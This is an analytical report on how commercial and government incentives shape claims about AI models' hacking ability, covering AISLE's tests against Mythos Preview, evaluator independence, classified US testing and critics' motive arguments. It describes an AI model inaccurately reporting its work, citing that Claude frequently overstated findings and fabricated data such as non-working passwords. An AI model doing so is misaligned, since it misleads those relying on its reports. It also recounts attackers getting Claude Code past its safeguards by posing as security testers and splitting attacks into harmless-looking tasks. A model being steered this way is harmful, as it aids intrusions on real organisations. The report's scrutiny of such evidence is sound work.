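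In late October 2025, Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and denied that the groups were using AI as it described. MIT Sloan responded by taking the paper down and posting a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. It also rewrote its own article about the research. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, opens with an editor's note, still there in May 2026, that the working paper is being updated. MIT's notices don't explain what was wrong with the paper, as a retraction normally would, though Techzine calls this a retraction.

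Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that attackers were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare now. All three are reasonable, but none depends on the 80% figure.

This is a stronger case of bias than most because nearly all the mistakes favoured a company selling AI-based defence. The narrow total, the blanket labels, the irrelevant sources and the rewording each made AI look more important. Carelessness could have produced the same errors, though, and a research group that depends on members gains from a striking number whether or not a vendor helps to produce it.

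The true share of attacks that involve some help from AI remains unknown. Gooding cites the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which found criminals using AI for phishing emails and faked voices, but found ransomware that runs on AI only in demonstrations. Investigators usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email that let an attacker in. The 80% figure therefore has no support, but the lack of confirmed cases doesn't show that the share is near zero.

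### AISLE's test of small models

A security vendor with a competing product may gain by making a particular AI model look ordinary rather than more dangerous. AISLE was in that position when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It sells a system that finds and fixes software flaws using whichever AI models suit the task. If customers had decided that only Mythos could do this work, AISLE would have had trouble selling its system.

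Within two days of Anthropic's Mythos announcement, Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, published a reply titled *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He reported that small, cheap models "recovered much of the same analysis" as Mythos on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. He concluded that the lasting advantage in AI security lies in the system around a model and the expertise built into it, which is what AISLE sells. But he could also cite AISLE's record, including 15 flaws it had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

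Fort's main test used a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, for which Mythos had written an exploit that gives an attacker complete control. Fort cut out the function that contained the flaw and gave it to eight models. He told them that the function handled data from the network and that the sender controlled a particular length value, then asked them to look for vulnerabilities. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight models, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, found the flaw.

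The models therefore started with the right code and a strong hint about what to check. Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort had disclosed that the tests didn't involve finding flaws in a whole codebase, but anyone who read only that eight out of eight models "detected" the flaw could easily have missed this limitation.

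The models did worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, where they had to work out how two checks could contradict each other. Only one of the eight identified the whole attack, and another rated the code as robust.

A critic then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times on the original code and three times on the repaired code. The models found the flaw in every run on the original code, but also raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 files, so a model that was wrong about two thirds of them would produce more than 23,000 false reports. That is a worst case, since repaired code is more likely to look suspicious than ordinary code, but even a tenth of that error rate would overwhelm the maintainers. Fort published the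 result and argued that it showed why the system around the model matters.

Fort also asked the small models how they would exploit the flaw. The attack code was over 1,000 bytes long and the flaw left room for only about 304, so Mythos had split it across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this. Several proposed other ways around the limit, but Fort didn't run any of them, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. He acknowledged that Mythos stood apart in this kind of engineering.

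AISLE's second experiment answered some of the objections. In *System Over Model*, Fort built a simple scanner that prompts a model to describe a file, search it for flaws and review its own findings several times. Six models now had to find the FreeBSD flaw in the full 1,653-line file. They found it in 13 of 18 runs and raised only one false alarm in 18 runs on the repaired file. This comparison with Mythos is much fairer because Anthropic's harness also gave each copy of its model one file to start from.

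Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel without telling the model where to look. He used GPT-5.4-nano, a cheap, closed OpenAI model, so the scan is not evidence about small open models. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and Fort examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with coding assistants. Some were real, including a bug that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and was fixing. The security team was also investigating a 26-year-old memory flaw, which three open models could spot when Fort gave them the file containing it.

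The scan is good evidence that cheap models can find new bugs in well-tested software. It's weaker evidence that they would have found the flaw Mythos found, because Fort doesn't report where that flaw would have ranked among the hundreds of results. If it had ranked 200th, nobody would have looked at it. Fort puts the cost of all this work at under $100 in model use, excluding the time of the experts who sorted the results.

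Epoch AI took AISLE's results as one sign that models were already good at finding flaws before Mythos, but concluded that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting them. Fort's experiments support roughly this view. AISLE claims more in its advertising. Its *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* tells customers that most of the eight models "recovered the same analysis", which was true of the FreeBSD flaw but not of the OpenBSD one. Fort titled a later post *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*.

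AISLE was playing down one company's model while promoting AI security as a whole. Fort called the Mythos announcement "very good news" because it validated the category. A start-up selling AI security needs customers to believe in the technology and to doubt its most famous competitor.

### Vendors with early access

Security companies that got early access to Mythos Preview had an incentive to overstate its capability. If the model was extraordinary, they could offer customers something most rivals couldn't and sell protection against attackers who would soon have something similar. Epoch AI collected several of their statements, including Palo Alto Networks' description of frontier models as "exceptionally effective at identifying vulnerabilities" and Cloudflare's report that Mythos could combine minor bugs into a serious attack.

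Palo Alto Networks also praised OpenAI's models, which makes its statement less useful for judging Mythos but suggests that it wasn't only trying to flatter Anthropic. Cloudflare's claim is more informative because it describes a particular ability that others can test. Both companies would also have had some reason to hold back, since a model that finds and fixes flaws on its own could eventually replace services that security vendors sell.

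### Evaluators that depend on AI companies

Irregular has tested models for several competing AI companies. Epoch AI found scores from Irregular's CyScenarioBench in publications by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Such a firm wants repeat business, so it has a reason to avoid results its clients would dislike. It also has a reason to make models in general look dangerous, because companies have less reason to pay for tests of models they consider harmless.

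Concern for its reputation gives an evaluator a reason to report honestly. Suppose it has five equally valuable clients, and an unwelcome report carries a 20% risk of losing the client concerned. If it reports honestly, it loses an average of 0.2 clients. If it softens the report, there is a 10% chance that someone exposes this and half of its clients leave, so it loses an average of 0.25. Honesty is then slightly better for the evaluator. But if the chance of exposure is only 5%, the average loss from softening falls to 0.125 clients, and softening becomes the better choice. An evaluator with a single client would lose even less by softening, an average of 0.05 clients at a 10% risk of exposure.

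Reputation therefore protects readers best when an evaluator has many clients and outsiders can repeat its tests. Few companies develop frontier AI, and the findings that matter most for safety are often the hardest to check because outsiders can't repeat a test on a model that its maker has restricted.

Good evidence from another industry shows that this pressure can corrupt results. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some readings checked again. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. AI companies also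 choose who tests their models, though AI evaluators may be more careful than Gujarat's auditors were.

Irregular's results don't show whether it has given in to such pressure. On CyScenarioBench, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and its successor Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. These scores suited both Anthropic, which was warning the world about its model, and Google, which was arguing that its model fell short of a dangerous level. An evaluator that wanted to please everyone would produce this pattern, but so would an honest one if the models really differed that much, and Mythos Preview was also far ahead on tests that Irregular didn't run. Irregular told Epoch AI that the scores were comparable between companies. Using the same test for every client leaves less room for favours than designing a new one each time.

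Irregular found limits in GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra that fit poorly with OpenAI's High and Critical ratings. A firm that simply repeated its client's view would not have reported these limits, but the findings don't prove that Irregular is independent, because OpenAI risked little by looking cautious.

Readers could judge an evaluator's incentives better by knowing the terms of its work than by guessing from the scores. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. It added that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. At the time, METR took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free access and computing credits. Readers therefore need to know who could change or block a report as well as who paid for it.

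## What government agencies gain from alarm or from calm

Government agencies have reasons to overstate or understate AI hacking ability, even though they don't sell AI models or security software and readers often treat them as neutral when companies disagree. Agencies compete with one another for money and legal powers, and a frightening threat can help them win both. They also have reasons to play a threat down, because officials get blamed if the public panics or markets fall.

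### The threat-inflation argument

Critics suspected security officials of exaggerating cyber threats long before AI systems could hack. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that the United States might be experiencing threat inflation. Political scientists use this term for elites' attempts to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Senator Carl Levin, for example, had said that cyberattacks could approach weapons of mass destruction in their effects. Brito and Watkins found no publicly verifiable evidence of such a threat.

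Brito and Watkins compared the cybersecurity debate with the run-up to the Iraq War, when officials made alarming claims from secret evidence and the press repeated them. The public evidence about cyberattacks was often trivial. An influential report from the think tank CSIS had cited the fact that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. A probe is like checking whether a door is locked, and it takes little skill. Brito and Watkins also described a "cyber-industrial complex" of contractors, officials and members of Congress who gained from higher spending and could help create demand for it. They wanted officials to drop the apocalyptic language and declassify their evidence.

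In defence of the warnings, agencies often can't publish what they know without revealing how they know it, but the public still can't tell a well-founded secret warning from a bad one. Later attacks provide a better defence. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world and did damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. Warnings of serious harm were therefore justified, although no cyberattack since 2011 has killed people on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. The definition of threat inflation also requires a disinterested analysis to compare the warning with. Without one, the charge rests on motive alone, and Mercatus also had a motive because it generally favours less regulation.

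Companies raised most of the alarm about AI hacking in 2026, and outsiders could check some of their evidence, such as the flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox. The US government's tests are much harder to check because the most important ones have been secret since June.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order, published by the White House, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (which defends civilian government networks) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking ability of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. That phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model is covered. The Federation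 of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both.

A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government can help choose. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

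The order's provisions on money and staff are modest and include no new funding. The White House budget office had 30 days to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for developers of AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. The government's personnel office had 60 days to expand hiring of security specialists through the US Tech Force, a recruitment scheme launched in December 2025. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the scheme had hired only 10 people by June.

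### Which agencies gained from the alarm

The order therefore did more for agencies' mandates than for their budgets, and the NSA gained most. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that the head of an intelligence agency, not a civilian body, makes the final decision. CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian test centre, was already doing similar work. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models.

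Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group to do CAISI's job. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, called the order a win for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both had wanted security to count for more in evaluations.

The intelligence agencies may also get much more money. The White House approved a classified request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies, according to Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, which relays a New York Times report. That is 900 times CAISI's regular annual funding of $10 million. The agencies want the chips to run the newest models on secret networks. A finding that the models are good at hacking supports the request whether or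 not they are dangerous when others use them, because the request depends on the models being useful to spies.

Alarm did lead to new powers. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that concern about Mythos had helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review of new models. But Anthropic raised that concern, and no public evidence suggests that the NSA exaggerated a test result to win its new role. CAISI's experience also complicates the theory that agencies gain from alarm, because CAISI lost influence to other agencies although its subject became a national priority. Officials have this incentive to raise an alarm only if they expect their own agency to get the resulting work.

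### Reasons to reassure the public

In December 2026 the NSA issued an alarming statement and a calming one on the same subject. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weakened some of the encryption now in use. The NSA called this, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It also said in a joint statement with two other government bodies that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. Both statements can be true because spies can collect encrypted data now and read it years later, which means organisations may need to upgrade well before anyone can break the encryption.

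*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. The public heard nothing until December, though officials had known for months.

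If this account is right, officials and companies withheld a finding for months, and outsiders were calmer than the evidence justified. That falls outside this report's definition of understatement, because no agency had published a lower estimate. The motive is uncertain, since several aims could have led to the delay. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research, and secrecy also gave defenders time to prepare. He also describes the government and industry as trying to warn people without causing panic.

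### Protecting the NSA's own tools

The NSA both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. A zero-day it uses for spying becomes much less useful once the software's maker fixes it, so the agency has a reason to keep quiet about some of the flaws that AI finds. It has kept flaws secret before. The WannaCry outbreak of 2017 spread through an exploit that, according to Microsoft, was stolen from the NSA. Microsoft had released a fix only two months earlier.

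The NSA now judges AI models that it also wants to use. *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) cites sources who said the agency was already using Mythos Preview in April. In August its deputy director said it wanted "access to all the models" (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*, 2026). Under the June order, the NSA may have a new model for up to 30 days before the makers of widely used software can search their own code with it. The order also makes the NSA a co-founder of a clearinghouse that helps organisations find and fix flaws, which gives it a formal defensive duty too.

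The claim that the NSA would distort a finding to protect its tools is still an inference, since nobody has published a case in which it hid an AI-discovered flaw or changed a model's rating for this reason. The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because records of it would almost certainly be classified.

### Public scrutiny of classified results

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration finished its testing framework by the August deadline. The administration did not publish the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that five Democratic senators complained of a "black-box" process and asked for an unclassified explanation. According to The Information's *Trump Administration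 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later withheld key documents about the framework from a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement with the group.

The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. It also keeps the tasks out of models' training data. But these are much weaker reasons to hide the results. CAISI has published models' scores on PortBench, a programming test whose tasks it keeps private. The NSA could likewise publish how many models it had tested and how many had crossed the threshold.

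Without such figures, the public depends largely on the companies for information. The government may share its assessments with developers, who can advertise a favourable one and stay silent about a bad one. Anthropic, for example, advertised CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards. Hickok adds that the order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress.

Secret findings can still affect which models people can use. VandeHei reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the tests are less voluntary than the label suggests, and because the findings are secret, outsiders can't judge whether the agency was too cautious or too lenient.

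The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, which leaves nobody outside the process to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's tests. These centres don't depend on money from AI companies, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. They would therefore be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

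The Pentagon's testing office has also removed its weapons test reports from public view. An official cited the risk that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An analyst at a taxpayers' group replied that Congress would have much less information when deciding what to buy. Officials may be sincere about security in both cases, but secrecy also protects them from criticism when a programme performs badly.

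### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

CAISI used to publish many of its results. About a week after the June order, officials including Cairncross told it to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented the order, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

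This is the best-documented case of officials interfering with the publication of findings on AI, but their reason is less clear. Security may have been one motive, though some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations. Neither report alleges that anyone changed a result. In August, however, the Commerce Department weakened a protection against such changes by removing from its scientific integrity policy commitments not to suppress, delay or alter data. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) criticised the change for its possible effect on economic statistics, but the policy covers the whole department, including CAISI.

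Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes results, including its tests of Mythos. The Associated Press puts the institute's annual budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million, or roughly $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a ratio of almost six, but counts an extra $5 million a year that CAISI gets from a loan, so the two estimates of the British budget are close. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

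Neither body can force a company to hand over a model. Both test unreleased models by agreement, often with some safeguards removed, so like hired evaluators, they risk losing access if a company dislikes their results. CAISI has a further reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which has lobbied for the agency to receive more resources.

There is no documented case in which either body softened a finding to keep its access. Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. The UK institute has evidently reported problems without losing access. However, the companies chose which problems to publish, and publishing a problem that was fixed before launch can make a company look careful.

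### How rivalry might affect tests of Chinese models

Rivalry with China gives U.S. officials reasons to overstate or understate what Chinese models can do. Those who want other countries to buy American AI benefit if Chinese models look weak, while those who want tighter export controls benefit if Chinese models look threatening.

The first motive was obvious when CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The gap in the tests was large, and the best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Lutnick's statement is good evidence that rivalry shaped how the government presented the finding,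 but not that it shaped the scores.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five fields. The evaluation gives enough detail to look for bias in the tests.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
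| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and the chance of success rises as the student's ability increases relative to the question's difficulty. The five fields count equally. Each additional 200 points on the scale triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were more than 12 times as high. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months.

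The choice of benchmarks explains most of this disagreement. DeepSeek's model was 33 to 39 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the first three tests in the table, but no more than 7 points behind on the other six. CAISI developed two of those three tests, which might make a sceptic suspicious, but DeepSeek's gap is similar on the third, which was produced by the ARC Prize Foundation and not by the government. Opus 4.6, an American model, also fell 16 to 25 points behind GPT-5.5 on the same three. They seem to be harder tests that separate strong models, whereas several of the others are close to saturated.

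CAISI also took precautions against bias. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. It also reported that DeepSeek's model cost less to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, a finding Lutnick had little reason to publicize. The hacking result is the least certain, because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% from a subset of the tasks, whose size it did not state.

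A second test, run jointly by the UK institute and CAISI (2026) in July, had similar results. It assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. British officials have less reason than American officials to flatter American companies, though Britain is a close ally of the United States and its officials also depend on those companies for access to their models.

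The Kimi assessment was only partly reassuring. The model completed the whole network attack in one of 10 attempts, and the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had initial access. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. If officials had wanted only to make Chinese AI look weak, they would probably have left these findings out.

Rivalry may have affected which findings the public sees more than it affected the scores. CAISI released the Kimi assessment about six weeks after officials reportedly told it to stop publishing, and the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But CAISI can also test a downloadable model without the Chinese company's cooperation, so it doesn't risk losing future access if it publishes a bad result. Rivalry and CAISI's dependence on American companies for access would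 both lead to more public reports on Chinese models than on American ones.

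## How critics use motives to dismiss findings

Critics of AI hacking claims often cite the publisher's motives, as they did when Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in November 2025 and when it announced Mythos Preview five months later. Only some of these critics also had evidence against the claims, and motive alone is a much weaker argument than it sounds.

### The espionage report and its critics

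Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers told Claude Code that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They had also built software that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and passed them to copies of Claude. Claude scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. The targets, about 30 in all, were technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

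Most of the argument was about Anthropic's estimate that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but didn't define a unit of work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Measured by time, Claude did at least 86% of that job. But "tactical work" excludes the labour of building the framework.

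Anthropic also included a caveat that makes the campaign sound less alarming. Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Kevin Beaumont, who had attacked the MIT ransomware figure a few weeks earlier, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) also objected to the lack of indicators and noted that US agencies had recently published them for another Chinese campaign.

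Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that Claude had complied with attackers as often as Anthropic claimed. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why models give attackers "what they want 90% of the time" when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and hallucinations. The researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's report "marketing guff", according to Digitpatrox.

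Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their own favour. The Stack also quotes him accusing Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

### Anthropic's reply and later evidence

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Klein also conceded much of what the critics had said about human labour. He said that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and that a person had to review Claude's work between steps. He estimated that the operation would have needed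 a team of about ten without Claude.

The report had named China without giving evidence, but Klein later supplied some. He said the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, their targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and they kept office hours and apparently stopped work for a Chinese holiday. He said he couldn't disclose everything. Anthropic had not answered LeCun when IBTimes UK published *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

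Little independent corroboration has followed. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attackers' techniques, describes the attackers in its entry on the campaign as having a "likely China nexus". But nearly every detail in the entry matches Anthropic's account and is cited to the same source, so the entry repeats the finding without confirming it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that anyone could now download similar frameworks. This makes the 2025 account more plausible, though both reports come from the same company. One of the new cases, a Russian espionage operation, has some outside support because Microsoft had described the same method of theft and malware delivery in July. This support is a reason to trust Anthropic's investigators in general,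 but it isn't evidence about the 2025 campaign or how much of it AI carried out. The new report also calls the 2025 attackers "suspected" state-sponsored, a qualification the original report left out.

### The accusations about Mythos

The day after the Mythos announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "we were played", though he also thought the demonstration showed a need for better regulation. Within a week, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. He agreed in the same post that the new models could write effective exploits without human help and that people who were panicking were right about the problem.

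On the podcast Core Memory, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He compared the company to someone who says he has built a bomb and is about to drop it on you, then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, but only if he chooses you as a customer. HotNews' *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, which relays Business Insider's report, adds that Altman accepted some safety concerns as legitimate. His comparison is wrong about the $100 million, which was the value of the free use Anthropic offered its partners, not a price it charged them.

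The computer scientist and author Cal Newport wrote in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that readers should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone verifies them independently.

These critics used four kinds of argument, often in the same post. Some cited only a motive, while others also said that the claim lacked evidence or that other evidence contradicted it. LeCun, and to some extent Altman, alleged a plan to keep AI in fewer hands.

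### Motive alone

Altman's comparison offers a reason Anthropic might call Mythos dangerous, but it isn't evidence about whether Mythos is dangerous. Someone who sells shelters profits from a real bomb at least as much as from an imaginary one. Anthropic would have wanted to announce an exceptional hacking model whether or not it had built one, so its motive can't show whether it did. Philosophers call the mistake of using a motive to refute a finding a circumstantial ad hominem, which means attacking a claim by pointing to the speaker's circumstances.

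Motives do matter when a finding depends on the publisher's word. Only Anthropic has the logs behind its espionage figure of 80 to 90%, so a reader who doubts the company has good reason to doubt the figure. Mozilla examined and fixed the Firefox flaws, so that claim doesn't depend on Anthropic's word alone. Anthropic had much the same commercial interest in both claims, but that interest should make readers doubt the espionage figure far more.

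Readers who follow Newport's rule and discount everything an AI company publishes until someone verifies it will treat a technical post that describes particular flaws much like an advertising slogan. An unverified claim may also be true. A bank that ignored the Mythos announcement until independent tests came out would have lost weeks it could have spent searching its own software for flaws. Readers can reasonably trust a publisher less when it has a stake in the claim, by an amount that depends on how often such publishers make false claims, without assuming the claim is false.

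### Motive and missing evidence

Beaumont's complaint is stronger because anyone can check that the report lacks the indicators. Their absence is harder to interpret. Digitpatrox quotes one critic as saying that it "strongly suggests they don't want to be called out", but this follows only if an honest publisher would have included the indicators.

There is some reason to think so. The Stack pointed out that five weeks earlier the security firm Volexity had published indicators with its own report on a China-linked group that it believed was using language models. Anthropic included a section for indicators in its account of the Russian operation in 2026, so it has no general rule against publishing them. But the 2025 attackers relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, whose fingerprints would also have matched a lot of ordinary security testing. The attackers' network addresses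 would still have been useful.

Indicators wouldn't have settled the main dispute, because they can show that an attacker was in a network but not whether Claude or a person chose the next command. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked for more relevant evidence: prompts, code samples, failures, and how often people had stepped in. Anthropic could have let an outside reviewer check its logs for this evidence without publishing anything that would help attackers.

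Schneier and David Lie made a similar complaint in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, pointing out that Anthropic had not disclosed how often Mythos flagged sound code as vulnerable. Too many false alarms can overwhelm the experts who check the reports, as AISLE's first test suggested. Schneier and Lie concluded that outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic's showcased examples were representative. They added that their criticism was not "an indictment of Anthropic".

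In an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, Schneier said that Mythos "might not be" a step change. He went further in June, when he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also complained in the post that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. A commenter, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier couldn't make that statement without the data. Drake was right, since the missing data might have favoured either side.

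Critics can object to missing evidence without citing a motive. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning". According to Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Martin objected that Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape law enforcement. This objection would be just as strong if Amodei had no commercial motive, and he could answer it by explaining those points.

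### Motive and contrary evidence

Contrary evidence can refute a claim, and a motive may then help explain why the publisher made the mistake. But much of the contrary evidence that critics offered was about a slightly different claim from the one they were disputing.

Marcus correctly pointed out that Anthropic had tested Mythos with sandboxing off, which made the task easier than a real attack. Anthropic had disclosed this. His point was a good answer to the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, who had worried that children might accidentally bring down the power grid. It was weaker against Anthropic's Firefox result, because that result described what the model could do without sandboxing.

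Newport argued that the ability to find flaws wasn't new, since Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500. He also described Mythos's score of 83.1% on a security benchmark, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, as solid incremental progress. The same change sounds more impressive as a drop in the failure rate from 33.4% to 16.9%, or about half. Neither description shows how many more systems the model could break into. Opus 4.6's record of finding flaws is also little evidence of whether Mythos was better at developing exploits, where Anthropic had reported the largest improvement.

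Newport then cited Stanislav Fort, Schneier and the chief executive of Hugging Face as if they had reached similar conclusions separately. But the Hugging Face executive was describing Fort's experiment, as a reader pointed out in the comments, and Schneier had cited the same work in his own posts. All three citations therefore depended largely on one set of tests by AISLE, which sells a competing product and had given the models the relevant code. People who took the Anthropic campaign more seriously made the same kind of mistake if they counted MITRE's entry as a second source.

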